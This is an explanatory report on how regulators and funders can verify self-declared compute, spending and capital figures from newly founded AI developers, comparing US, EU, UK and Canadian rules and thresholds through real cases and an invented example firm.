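# Verifying self-reported compute and investment figures for newly founded AI developers

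## What do new AI developers declare, and why is it hard to check?

Companies that train AI models sometimes have to disclose how much computing power they use, how much money they spend and how much they have raised. Some laws and public funding schemes depend on these figures. An established company can support its financial figures with audited accounts, which are financial statements that include an independent auditor's opinion. A company that is a few months old has no audited accounts, so its figures start as a self-declaration, which is a statement the company makes on its own responsibility and that nobody outside it checks at the time.

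Computing power appears on the list partly because it is easier to measure than most other features of AI. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues that many properties of advanced models are difficult to verify directly, even for the people who built them. Computing power needs physical chips, usually in large data centres, and outsiders can in principle detect and measure those. The board adds that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

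### The figures themselves

The smallest unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation with two decimal numbers, such as 3.7 × 2.4. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), partner Guido Appenzeller says that the H100, an Nvidia chip many AI developers use, can do about four quadrillion of these per second. A person doing one every second without sleeping would complete about 31.5 million in a year, and would need about 127 million years to match one second of the chip's work.

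Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model, regardless of how fast they are performed. One H100 running at Appenzeller's rate for a 48-hour weekend would perform about 7 × 10^20 operations (FLOP). A thousand H100s would perform the same number in under three minutes. Real training runs achieve only a share of a chip's peak speed. This share, called utilisation, is one reason honest estimates differ.

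A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so ten chips over eight hours make 80 GPU-hours. Compute providers, the companies that rent out AI chips, usually bill in this unit. A bill in GPU-hours is good evidence of how long a customer held the chips, but weaker evidence of what the customer calculated on them, since a rented chip can sit idle.

Development expenditure is money paid or owed for building, training, securing and testing AI models. If a developer has paid $3,000 for rented chips and owes a security tester $1,000, its development expenditure is $4,000, although only $3,000 has left its bank account.

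Capital raised is the money that investors put into a company in exchange for part of it. A baker who sells a quarter of her shop to her brother for $20,000 has raised $20,000. That money is not revenue from customers, and she may not have spent it yet. The sale implies that the whole shop is worth $80,000, but nobody has paid that amount. News reports on AI firms often give the capital raised and the implied value of the company in the same sentence, and the capital raised is the smaller number. Some investors contribute cloud credits, which are prepaid or donated computing time, instead of cash.

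Sometimes a firm cannot work out its own total training compute. Many startups take someone else's published model and train it further on specialized material such as legal texts. Appenzeller points out that the published model typically comes without any record of its training, so the startup knows how much compute it added but has to guess how much the original model used.

### What an accountant can vouch for

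If a startup says it spent $3 million on rented chips last quarter, how far an outsider can rely on that number depends on what an accountant has done with it. The table follows *Choosing the Right Service* (2020), a brochure by the International Federation of Accountants, and uses the startup's chip bill as the example.

| Level | What happens to the $3 million figure | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
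| Unaudited management figures | The finance chief takes it from the firm's own books | The firm's word |
| Agreed-upon procedures | An accountant carries out specific checks, such as comparing the figure with every invoice from the compute provider, and lists the results | Findings on those checks, with no overall opinion |
| Review | An accountant mainly questions management and looks for figures that do not fit together | Limited assurance: nothing came to light that suggests a serious error |
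| Full audit | An auditor works out where errors or fraud are likely and gathers evidence on those points | Reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, on the financial statements as a whole |

In a compilation, an accountant arranges the client's own data into proper financial statements. The accountant does no testing and makes no inquiries with management, according to *Compilation, Review or Audit*, a guide by the US accounting firm Adams Brown. Compiled statements therefore belong with the unaudited figures, even if they look professional and carry an accountant's name.

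Agreed-upon procedures provide no assurance. The US Government Accountability Office, which sets standards for audits of public money, warns in *Standards for Attestation Engagements and Reviews of Financial Statements* that they yield neither an opinion nor a conclusion, and that whoever requests them may find another kind of engagement more suitable. But they may be more useful than a review for checking a single declared number, because the person who needs the number can choose the checks. They can also cover non-financial figures. IFAC gives tracing the use of grant funds and recalculating a volume of greenhouse gas emissions as examples, and recalculating GPU-hours from a provider's usage logs seems similar. However, the accountant performs only the checks specified. If the startup also rented chips from a second provider that nobody listed, the total will omit them even though the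 report is accurate.

Good price information is scarce. IFAC gives no amounts and says that fees vary with a company's size, structure and complexity. Holdings' *Audit vs Review vs Compilation*, a vendor's glossary entry, gives illustrative prices of $4,000 for a compilation, $6,000 for a review and $22,000 for an audit. Each price is for a different small US nonprofit, with annual revenues ranging from $150,000 to $800,000, so the ratios between them are rough. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of dollars in the bank would presumably pay far more for an audit, but only a small fraction of what it spends on chips. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost for such a firm, because an auditor needs a completed period to audit.

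### When the first accounts arrive

Every UK company must file annual accounts with Companies House, the national company registry. A new company's first financial year begins on the day of incorporation. Unless the company changes the date, the year ends on the last day of the month in which the first anniversary falls, so it usually lasts slightly more than twelve months. A private company has until 21 months after incorporation to file its first accounts, or three months after the end of the financial year if that is later. A private company incorporated on 1 January 2025 would have until 1 October 2026.

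The EU sets an outer limit and leaves the details to its members. Under the European Union's *Directive 2013/34/EU* (2013), companies must publish their approved annual accounts within a reasonable period. Article 30, which opens the directive's *Chapter 7 Publication*, caps that period at 12 months after the balance sheet date. A firm with a first financial year of twelve months could therefore publish nothing for two years, unless its own country is stricter. (The cap is that of the text as it stood in 2020; the current consolidated version of the directive dates from 18 March 2026.)

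UK accounts may be unaudited when they arrive. A company is normally exempt from audit if it counts as small, which means meeting any two of three conditions: turnover of at most £15 million a year, total assets of at most £7.5 million, and an average of at most 50 employees. In the first financial year, only that year's figures matter. A laboratory with no revenue and 40 researchers could therefore qualify with a billion pounds in the bank, because it would fail only the asset test. Some companies are excluded from the exemption, including public companies and members of certain groups. Shareholders with at least 10% of the issued share capital, or of any class of shares, can also require an audit if they give notice at least a month before the financial year ends. This rule gives no such right to a regulator or grant office that holds no shares.

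Small companies have also been able to keep their profit and loss accounts off the public register. Under Companies House guidance last updated in August 2025, they must file these accounts from 1 April 2027. That would help verify spending figures but not training compute, because companies don't have to report FLOP or GPU-hours in their accounts.

### A billion dollars before the first balance sheet

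The wait does little harm for most new businesses, because few spend enough in their first 18 months to concern a national regulator. AI developers are different, and Ineffable Intelligence in London is a well-documented case. Kahn (2026) traced its history through the UK register in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The investor George Rose set up the company in November 2025, and David Silver, a researcher who had just left Google DeepMind, became a director in January 2026. On 27 April 2026 the company announced that it had raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed round (a startup's first major sale of shares) that Europe had seen. The deal valued the company at $5.1 billion, according to CNA's *UK-based AI startup Ineffable raises $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed financing*.

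CorpSignals, a commercial aggregator of company data, gives the incorporation date as 19 November 2025 in *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd*. If that is right and the company keeps the standard dates, its first financial year ends on 30 November 2026 and its first accounts are due on 19 August 2027, almost 16 months after the announcement. The big decisions come well before then. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, on a new generation of Nvidia chips. Google and Nvidia had both invested in the April round. An investor that also sells computing time can pay for its shares partly in credits, and the headline total would be the same either way.

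Public money also went in early. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, put $20 million into the round. The government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested, but the amount is confidential. *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), calls specific investment figures commercially sensitive and gives only the fund's typical investment, around £1–10 million. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the contributions add up to the $1.1 billion. There is some early evidence on capital, because CorpSignals lists three statements of capital from March to May 2026, which UK companies file when they issue new shares. However, the company fills in these forms itself, and they do not show what it has spent or how much computing it has done.

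Other new AI developers resemble Ineffable. Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, founded by the former Meta scientist Yann LeCun, had raised more than $1 billion when it was a month old and had 12 employees, according to DT Next's *Meta's former AI chief's startup valued at $3.5 bn*. Recursive Superintelligence was four months old and had about 20 employees when it raised at least $500 million. The final sum might reach $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*, so the best public figure for its capital was uncertain by a factor of two. Both firms were well below the 50-employee threshold in the UK's test for a small company.

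A company can also reach high revenue before it has to file any accounts. a16z mentions a company that reached $500 million in annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) after about 15 months. A private UK company of that age would have another six months to file its first accounts.

### Reasons to declare less, and reasons to declare more

A firm close to a regulatory threshold gains by declaring less, because staying below the threshold spares it the reports, assessments and legal staff that the rules would require. These demands are hardest on the smallest teams. Appenzeller, of Andreessen Horowitz, describes startups of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law, that spend much of their investors' money on computing. Andreessen Horowitz funds such companies and argues their case to lawmakers, so it has an interest in stressing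 the burden. Even so, its description of how little these teams know about regulation suggests that some low figures will be mistakes.

A low figure can also be true. a16z warns that companies may get around a threshold by outsourcing their training costs. A firm that pays a partner to do part of the training, and leaves the partner's costs out of its own total, might still report its own spending accurately, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with its books. a16z uses this as an argument against thresholds on computing power or training cost, but it names no firm that has done it, so it is unclear how common the practice is. It would prefer that laws use revenue, which is a simpler figure, but a laboratory with a billion dollars and no product would then count as small.

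A new AI developer gains by declaring more when it seeks a grant, free computing time or investment. Funders want to know that an applicant can use what they give, and investors like to see scale. These claims are often too vague to check. Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded in August 2026, had 43 people when it announced a $1.2 billion seed round that December. Dean (2026) wrote in *Our Seed Round* that "we are already running experiments at a scale on par with much larger organizations." He did not name the organisations or give a number of chips, GPU-hours or FLOP. He also wrote that the team's productivity per person was at least ten times what it had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics". Both claims may be true, but an accountant would have nothing to check them against.

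A firm can have both motives in the same month and satisfy both without making a false statement. It can tell investors how many chips it has reserved for next year and tell a regulator how many operations it has completed so far. The two figures could differ a hundredfold and both be correct, so anyone checking one against the other needs to know what each counts and over which dates.

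## Which laws depend on a declared figure, and how do they treat a firm with no history?

Most US laws and bills on advanced AI set a training compute threshold, which determines which models the law covers, and a monetary threshold, which determines which companies have the heavier duties. A new developer calculates both figures itself and, in most of the cases below, never has to report them. If it compares them with the thresholds and concludes that it is too small, it files nothing, and no official learns that it made the comparison.

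Neither California's law nor the main federal bill has a special rule for a company without accounts. Its treatment depends mostly on the look-back period, the past months or years over which a law adds up revenue or spending. A law that counts only last year's revenue will treat a company founded this year as small, however much it has spent.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (2025), as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) or other material modification. The definition covers computing power that the developer "has used, or intends to use", so a developer that plans a large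 enough run comes under the law when training starts, before the total passes the threshold.

The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer whose gross revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A new laboratory inside a rich technology group therefore counts as large from its first day, while an independent laboratory with the same chips and staff does not. Taking money from a minority investor would not normally change the independent laboratory's status, because a minority stake rarely brings control.

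The calendar-year rule can delay coverage by most of a year. A developer that takes in $600 million in February 2027 doesn't count as large until January 2028. Fast growth makes this worse. Andreessen Horowitz gives the example of a company with an annual run rate of $500 million after 15 months. That company would have earned about $42 million in its latest month, and its revenue for the previous calendar year could have been a small fraction of the threshold.

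SB 53 addresses a problem Appenzeller raised: a startup that fine-tunes someone else's model can't know how much compute the original took. To count as a frontier developer, the startup itself must have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. A startup that adds a small amount of training to a published model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however large the original run was. The wording is dense, though, and a cautious lawyer might want a regulator to confirm that reading.

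Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 but called its threshold of 10^26 operations only an acceptable starting point, because some powerful models may fall below it.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had no revenue threshold. It applied to a developer that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. A frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. (A $5 million cost threshold applied to models that a developer produces by training on a frontier model's outputs.) A company with no customers could meet this test in its first year. The amendments of March 2026 replaced it with California's test, which requires more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. This was probably the most important change in the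 amendments for a newly founded developer, since the heavier duties now begin when a firm has a big business instead of when it trains its first big model.

The two state laws also share a limit on whom they bind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that both impose obligations only on model developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which never became law, would also have put duties on compute providers and auditors. Those are the parties with their own records of what a developer used. (CSIS describes the unit in these laws as operations per second, which would be a speed. The thresholds count a total.)

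Illinois also has a law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, lists Illinois with California and New York among the states that have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, also groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related statutes. The Illinois law therefore probably uses a size test like California's, but laws with the same duties can set different thresholds, so a developer near any of these thresholds would need to check the Illinois text.

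The $500 million revenue figure also appears in bills that failed or stalled. Utah's HB 286 used it alongside the 10^26 threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and failed in the state senate after the White House objected. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630* has almost the same wording as California's definition.

### The European Union

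The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk", and it uses no money threshold to identify them. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model in the class on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

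Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Developers usually plan the size of a training run in advance because they have to reserve the chips, so the two weeks can start before the run does. The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means a compute figure. In the same notification, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument.

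The law applies in the same way whatever the company's age. The firm doesn't need a completed financial year, and it should know the figure it has to declare better than anyone else. Of the laws in force, this one also most clearly requires a developer to give a regulator its own compute estimate in writing.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte (R-California) introduced with Representative Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) in July 2026. It has three tiers, and each carries the duties of the tiers below it.

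| Tier | Compute | Gross revenues over 36 months | AI-related development expenditures over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No test | No test |
| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must meet the tests for both money spent and money earned to move up a tier. One that has spent $9 billion and earned $49 million stays in the lowest tier.

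The bill defines AI-related development expenditures as amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. Unpaid bills count because they have been incurred, and it does not matter how the firm treats the money in its accounts or tax returns. If a laboratory buys $500 million of servers for training and spreads the cost over five years, as accountants usually do with equipment, its first annual accounts would show a cost of about $100 million. Under the bill, the whole $500 million counts at once. A young company that buys its own chips could correctly declare a figure several times the one in its accounts. The definition does not cover running a finished model for customers, so a firm that uses the same chips for training and for customers has to divide the cost.

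The look-back period is 36 months, and the developer's status depends on the totals as of the first day of each calendar month. Nothing in the bill scales the figures up for a firm that has existed for less than three years, so a new firm simply adds up everything since its founding. Compared with California's rule, this brings a fast-growing firm in much sooner, because it can cross a threshold in March and count as large on 1 April. It then has 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the framework, and register. (For all firms, these duties start no earlier than a year after enactment.)

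Averaged over three years, the thresholds for the large tier are about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending per year. The revenue threshold is much lower than California's $500 million a year, which the sponsors had themselves used only weeks before. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that their discussion draft, released in early June, reserved its audits and risk frameworks for developers with annual revenue above that amount. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives no reason for the change. A likely explanation is that a revenue test alone would miss laboratories that train very large models before they sell much, though the bill's remaining revenue test would miss some of them too.

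The definition of an affiliate matters for new firms. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control, but the federal text, read literally, covers only control "through an intermediary". If a large company owned a new laboratory directly rather than through a holding company, the laboratory might be able to leave its parent's revenue out of its declared figure. The federal wording is probably a drafting error, and a court might well refuse to read it literally, but the omission could reduce the declared figure by billions of dollars.

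The definition of a frontier developer is also looser than California's. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, but omits California's wording about compute the developer itself has used. Because the count includes the original training run, it is less clear that a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model falls outside the definition.

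The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, which is odd because such advances are a reason to lower the thresholds: they let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute and money. If a laboratory with $200 million could one day train a model as dangerous as today's largest, only Congress could bring it into the large tier.

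The bill looks unlikely to pass in its current form. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only one step after introduction, a referral to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But by 1 December, Trahan was reworking the text and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Her version would override only less strict state laws, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Reports on the new version don't mention changes to the revenue or spending tests, but there may be some. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors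 will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic published a proposal called the Advanced AI Framework in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* and Quartz (2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The law firm Baker Botts adds in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that both dollar amounts are annual.

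Anthropic's spending threshold is $1 billion in one year, about three times as high as the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion over three years. Its revenue threshold is about thirty times as high. But a developer needs to meet only one of the two, so a firm with no customers can qualify on spending alone. The Next Web expected the test to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. That list omits the new laboratories with $1 billion or more in funding, which could qualify once they spend that much within a year.

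In the autumn Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts says the draft puts the framework's ideas into legislative form, but attributes the revenue-or-spending test only to the framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the AI commentator thezvi, describes the draft as the FRONTIER Act with some parts made stronger and others weaker, and judges it weaker overall. If the draft also adopted the FRONTIER Act's size test, a firm would have to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds rather than either one, and firms with large budgets but no revenue would fall outside the heavier tiers. Most of the public argument about the draft's "thresholds" concerned how much harm a model must threaten before the government can act, rather than firm size. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft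 a translation of the company's ideas that did not include everything it would like to see in law.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* also uses the either-or test. It would define a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in AI-derived revenue, or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, in the preceding calendar year. It keeps the 10^26 compute threshold. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and safety groups supported AI provisions then before the state senate, and that OpenAI and Google opposed them. The dispute seems to have been mainly about mandatory outside evaluations every four months, so it is weak evidence of what these companies think of a spending test.

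### Should spending or revenue decide?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI companies according to their total spending on AI research and development, instead of regulating each model, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argued that the compute used in one training run is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, partly because developers now improve models a good deal after the main run and let them compute for longer when answering. They considered total spending a better sign that a company works at the frontier, and argued that a high threshold would spare small companies entirely.

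Another argument for a spending test is that it would apply to a new firm while it is training its model, before it has earned any revenue. Ineffable Intelligence could use its whole $1.1 billion to train a model above 10^26 operations and still count as small in California, because it would have sold nothing. This matters if the danger can arise before any sale. The FRONTIER Act is evidently meant to address that possibility, since it would require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

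Andreessen Horowitz prefers revenue as the measure, partly because a developer can outsource its training costs. Spending on AI development also has no settled definition, so two honest firms could split the same chip bill differently between training and serving customers.

The FRONTIER Act's definition answers part of the outsourcing objection, because money a developer pays a partner to train a model counts as an amount paid for training. The gap remains where the partner bears the cost itself, for example in return for shares or a part of future sales. A payment in shares might still count as an amount "incurred", but the bill does not specify how to value it. A laboratory can also stay below a revenue threshold simply by delaying its first product, which requires no special contract and gives an auditor no grounds to object.

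Andreessen Horowitz's other argument is that regulation would burden small teams. This is a good argument against a low threshold, but it has little force against one of $1 billion a year, because the seven-person startups Appenzeller describes spend far less than that. A developer that spends $1 billion a year could hire ten lawyers at $500,000 each for half a percent of its budget.

A better argument for using revenue is that it tracks how many people a model reaches. A laboratory without customers can cause less harm through misuse because few outsiders can use its models. But its models could still be stolen, or an accident could happen inside the laboratory. How much weight to give each point depends on one's view of the risks.

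For firms with no history, Anthropic's spending test seems more sensible than the FRONTIER Act's. The Act requires a developer to calculate its spending, which is difficult, and then disregards the result if the developer has not also earned $50 million. This revenue condition excludes from the large tier the firms for which a spending test was useful, because established developers would meet a revenue test anyway.

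### One invented firm under every test

Example Labs is an invented company that starts on 1 October 2025 and is 14 months old on 1 December 2026. By then it has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a compute cost of $300 million, and offers it in the United States and the EU. It has spent $1.2 billion on AI development, including $1.1 billion spread evenly over the last 12 months, and has earned $5 million. It has no affiliates. The table treats the proposals as if they were already law and fully in effect.

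| Rule | Figure that counts on 1 December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, frontier developer | 2 × 10^26 against more than 10^26 operations | Covered |
| California SB 53, large frontier developer | 2025 revenue of at most $5 million against more than $500 million | Not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | $300 million in compute cost against more than $100 million | Covered |
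| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Same revenue test as California | Not a large frontier developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 2 × 10^26 against more than 10^25 FLOP | Covered, with systemic risk presumed |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | $5 million against more than $500 million in annual revenue | Not covered by the audit rules |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | 2 × 10^26 against more than 10^26 operations | Covered |
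| FRONTIER Act, large frontier developer | $1.2 billion in spending is enough, but $5 million in revenue is not | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | $1.1 billion against more than $1 billion in annual spending | Covered |
| Massachusetts amendment | About $190 million spent in 2025 against more than $1 billion | Not covered yet |

Illinois is missing from the table. If SB 315 has California's revenue test, Example Labs is not a large developer there either.

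The Massachusetts result would change within a month. In December 2026, the preceding calendar year is 2025, when Example Labs existed for only three months. On 1 January 2027, it becomes 2026, in which the firm will have spent $1.1 billion if it continues at the same rate. The firm would then be a large frontier developer, with no change in its business. Under Anthropic's framework, the firm already qualifies if "a year" means the last 12 months, but the news reports do not specify which year applies. If it means a calendar year, the result would be the same as in Massachusetts.

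Example Labs' annual spending is also only $100 million above Anthropic's threshold, and would fall below it if 10% of the spending counted as development had gone to something else, such as running the model for customers. Its compute is twice the American threshold, so if that figure were too high by slightly more than a factor of two, none of the American rules in the table except Anthropic's would apply. An error is much less likely to change the EU result, because the model's compute is twenty times the EU threshold.

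Example Labs would have met the FRONTIER Act's spending test on 1 October 2026, one year after it was founded, when its spending total was about $1.02 billion. Its status as a large frontier developer would then depend on revenue, and one customer contract worth $50 million could give it that status at the next monthly check. Even without that contract, it would have to do what the Act requires of any frontier developer, which is to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the government within 72 hours if it has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend its model in an emergency, whatever its revenue.

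### Who decides, and what a false figure costs

In the United States, a developer first decides for itself whether it meets the legal definitions, and an attorney general can later dispute that decision in court. In the EU, the provider must notify the Commission, which can also designate a model without waiting for the notification.

| Rule | What the firm files or publishes | Penalty for a false statement |
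|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A report with each new frontier model. Large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments | For large developers, up to $1 million per violation, for false statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers publish a safety framework and file a disclosure statement with a new state office | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
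| EU AI Act | A notification to the Commission within two weeks, with evidence that the model meets the condition | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A report with each new frontier model. Large developers also publish a safety framework and an audit summary, and register | $10,000 per day for false information in the registration, and up to $1 million per violation per day for knowingly false statements in the model report |

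The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act does not require a large developer to state its revenue, spending or training compute when it registers, or to attach evidence of any of them. The developer must give its names and addresses, three points of contact and its significant owners. For a privately held company, these include everyone with a stake of at least 5%, now or in the past five years. The developer must renew its registration every year and pay a fee. The model report covers subjects such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and risk assessment results, but not compute. The Under Secretary could prescribe the form of the registration and perhaps use that power to request more, but the list of required contents appears complete.

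A firm that registers therefore tells the government, without reporting a figure, that it has spent at least $1 billion and earned more than $50 million over three years. If it does not register, it implies that at least one of these is untrue or that it has no frontier model. Readers could compare the published list of registered developers with news reports of large funding rounds. But a firm could be missing from the list for a good reason, and readers could not tell which test it claimed to fail.

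The outside audit does not catch a firm that wrongly places itself below the threshold, because a firm hires the auditor only after concluding that it is large. The auditor then checks whether the firm follows its own safety framework, and gets access to the records needed to do so. The licensed verification organisations that the bill would create would not catch such a firm either, because they would work only with very large developers.

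No required document contains the spending figure, so a firm that gets it wrong would not necessarily have made a false statement. Its offence would be failing to meet the duties of its tier. Suppose Example Labs passed both tests but failed to register or publish a framework for 100 days after its deadline. The registration penalty would be $1 million, less than 0.1% of what the firm has spent. The general penalty for the missing framework could reach $100 million, because each day counts as a separate violation, though a court could impose far less. The bill protects statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but only those in the model report. It has no similar protection for a young firm that places itself in the wrong tier through an honest miscount.

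Penalties based on revenue would be small for a firm like Example Labs, which spends far more than it earns. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's framework would tie civil penalties to global annual revenue and increase them for repeated violations. Such penalties could be very large for an established company. For Example Labs, a penalty at the EU's rate of 3% would be $150,000, about what it spends in 75 minutes. The EU avoids this problem with an alternative maximum of €15 million, which applies however little a company earns. A law that covers firms because of their spending would probably need either a similar fixed amount or a penalty based on spending.

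## What do public funders and investors accept from a firm without accounts?

Most of the American laws and bills never require a young firm to show an official its figures. A firm that wants public money or computing time has to show them, because the funder can refuse its request. But funders face the same shortage of audited accounts as regulators. Canada requires financial statements anyway, and reimburses only bills the firm has already paid. The UK gives out small amounts of supercomputer time largely on the applicant's word. The EU lets a brand-new company bid for very large contracts if older companies take responsibility for it.

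### Canada's AI Compute Access Fund

The AI Compute Access Fund pays part of what small and medium-sized Canadian companies spend on renting AI chips. It opened in March 2025 with C$300 million and now has C$1 billion, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access*. The minister in charge had expected a couple of hundred requests and got 1,500. By late November 2026, the fund had committed more than C$118 million to 89 companies, an average of about C$1.3 million each.

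Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that runs the fund, set out the first call's eligibility rules in its *Program Guide* (2025). An applicant must be a for-profit company with fewer than 500 full-time employees and a research team in Canada. It must also have revenue or have completed at least a Series A round, which is usually a startup's first big sale of shares after its seed round. The rules set no minimum company age and no limit on revenue or assets.

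The Series A condition means ISED relies partly on private investors' judgement. Read literally, it also excludes some well-funded firms. Ineffable Intelligence raised its $1.1 billion in a seed round, so a Canadian equivalent with no revenue would have to persuade officials that a seed round of that size shows enough investor interest.

A company first opens an online account and verifies its identity. It then files a short statement of interest confirming that it meets the criteria and estimating its annual compute cost. Officials reply within five business days. At this stage the figures are self-declared.

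The full application needs more evidence. ISED's *Application Guide* lists the mandatory documents: the two most recent annual financial statements, a detailed budget, a list of directors, a commercialisation plan and the firm's contract with its compute provider (the compute service agreement). In the 2025 call, a firm still negotiating this contract could apply, but had to supply a copy before ISED would sign a funding agreement. Applicants also consent to a credit check, and ISED may look for information about them online. According to ISED's programme overview, *AI Compute Access Fund*, the department planned to consult AI experts from government and industry before choosing the winners.

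The compute service agreement is probably the most useful of these documents for checking a new firm, because another company has signed it. It can show the price and how much computing time the firm has reserved, but not whether the firm will use that time or what for.

The strongest check comes at payment. The firm must pay its provider first and can then claim back part of the cost, up to four times a year. Suppose a startup receives an invoice for $100,000 before tax: $90,000 for chip time, $4,000 for storage, $3,000 for a support plan and $3,000 for data transfer. The 2025 rules exclude support plans and data transfer, leaving $94,000 eligible. At the fund's new top rate of 80%, the startup would get back $75,200 and pay the other $24,800 itself.

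A programme officer must verify each claim before ISED pays it, and the department aims to finish its review within 30 business days. A bill that the firm pays at the start of a quarter could therefore go unreimbursed for about four and a half months. The delay is hard on small companies, but it also tests whether they have the capital they reported, since a firm that exaggerated its cash can't pay the bills. A firm also gains nothing by overestimating its compute costs in the application, because ISED reimburses only what the firm actually paid.

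The top rate applies only to Canadian-owned providers, and BetaKit reports that services from other providers get at most 50%. The 2025 terms were looser, covering up to two-thirds of the cost of computing in Canada even if the provider belonged to a foreign multinational, as long as it had a registered Canadian entity and kept the infrastructure and data in the country. Services from an American cloud company's data centre in Montreal would probably now get the lower rate. The difference between the two current rates is $300,000 on $1 million of eligible costs, so ISED has a good reason to check who owns the provider.

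Recipients also report every year on how they used the money and what technical progress they made. Their financial statements can be audited, but ISED also accepts statements that an accountant or the firm's own chief financial officer has prepared and signed. A recipient can therefore complete the process without an auditor, and a statement signed by its chief financial officer is still self-reported. This is a limited weakness because the fund pays against individual bills and relies less on the accounts.

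A more serious gap concerns related companies. A recipient can't claim for computing that it or a subsidiary sells, but the published exclusion does not mention parents, sister companies or investors. If a sister company billed a startup $1 million for computing that cost $500,000 to supply, an 80% reimbursement would leave the group with a $300,000 profit, and both the invoice and the payment would be real. The funding agreement that each recipient signs may well rule this out.

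ISED also leaves most sanctions to that agreement. The only sanction in the public rules is that a firm may lose funding if it misses its reporting deadlines. Some recipients have to repay the money in any case, because ISED can offer a loan instead of a grant, or a loan that it partly forgives if the company reaches agreed milestones.

The claims ISED receives would be of limited use to a regulator interested in development spending, because they can mix training with inference (running a finished model for customers).

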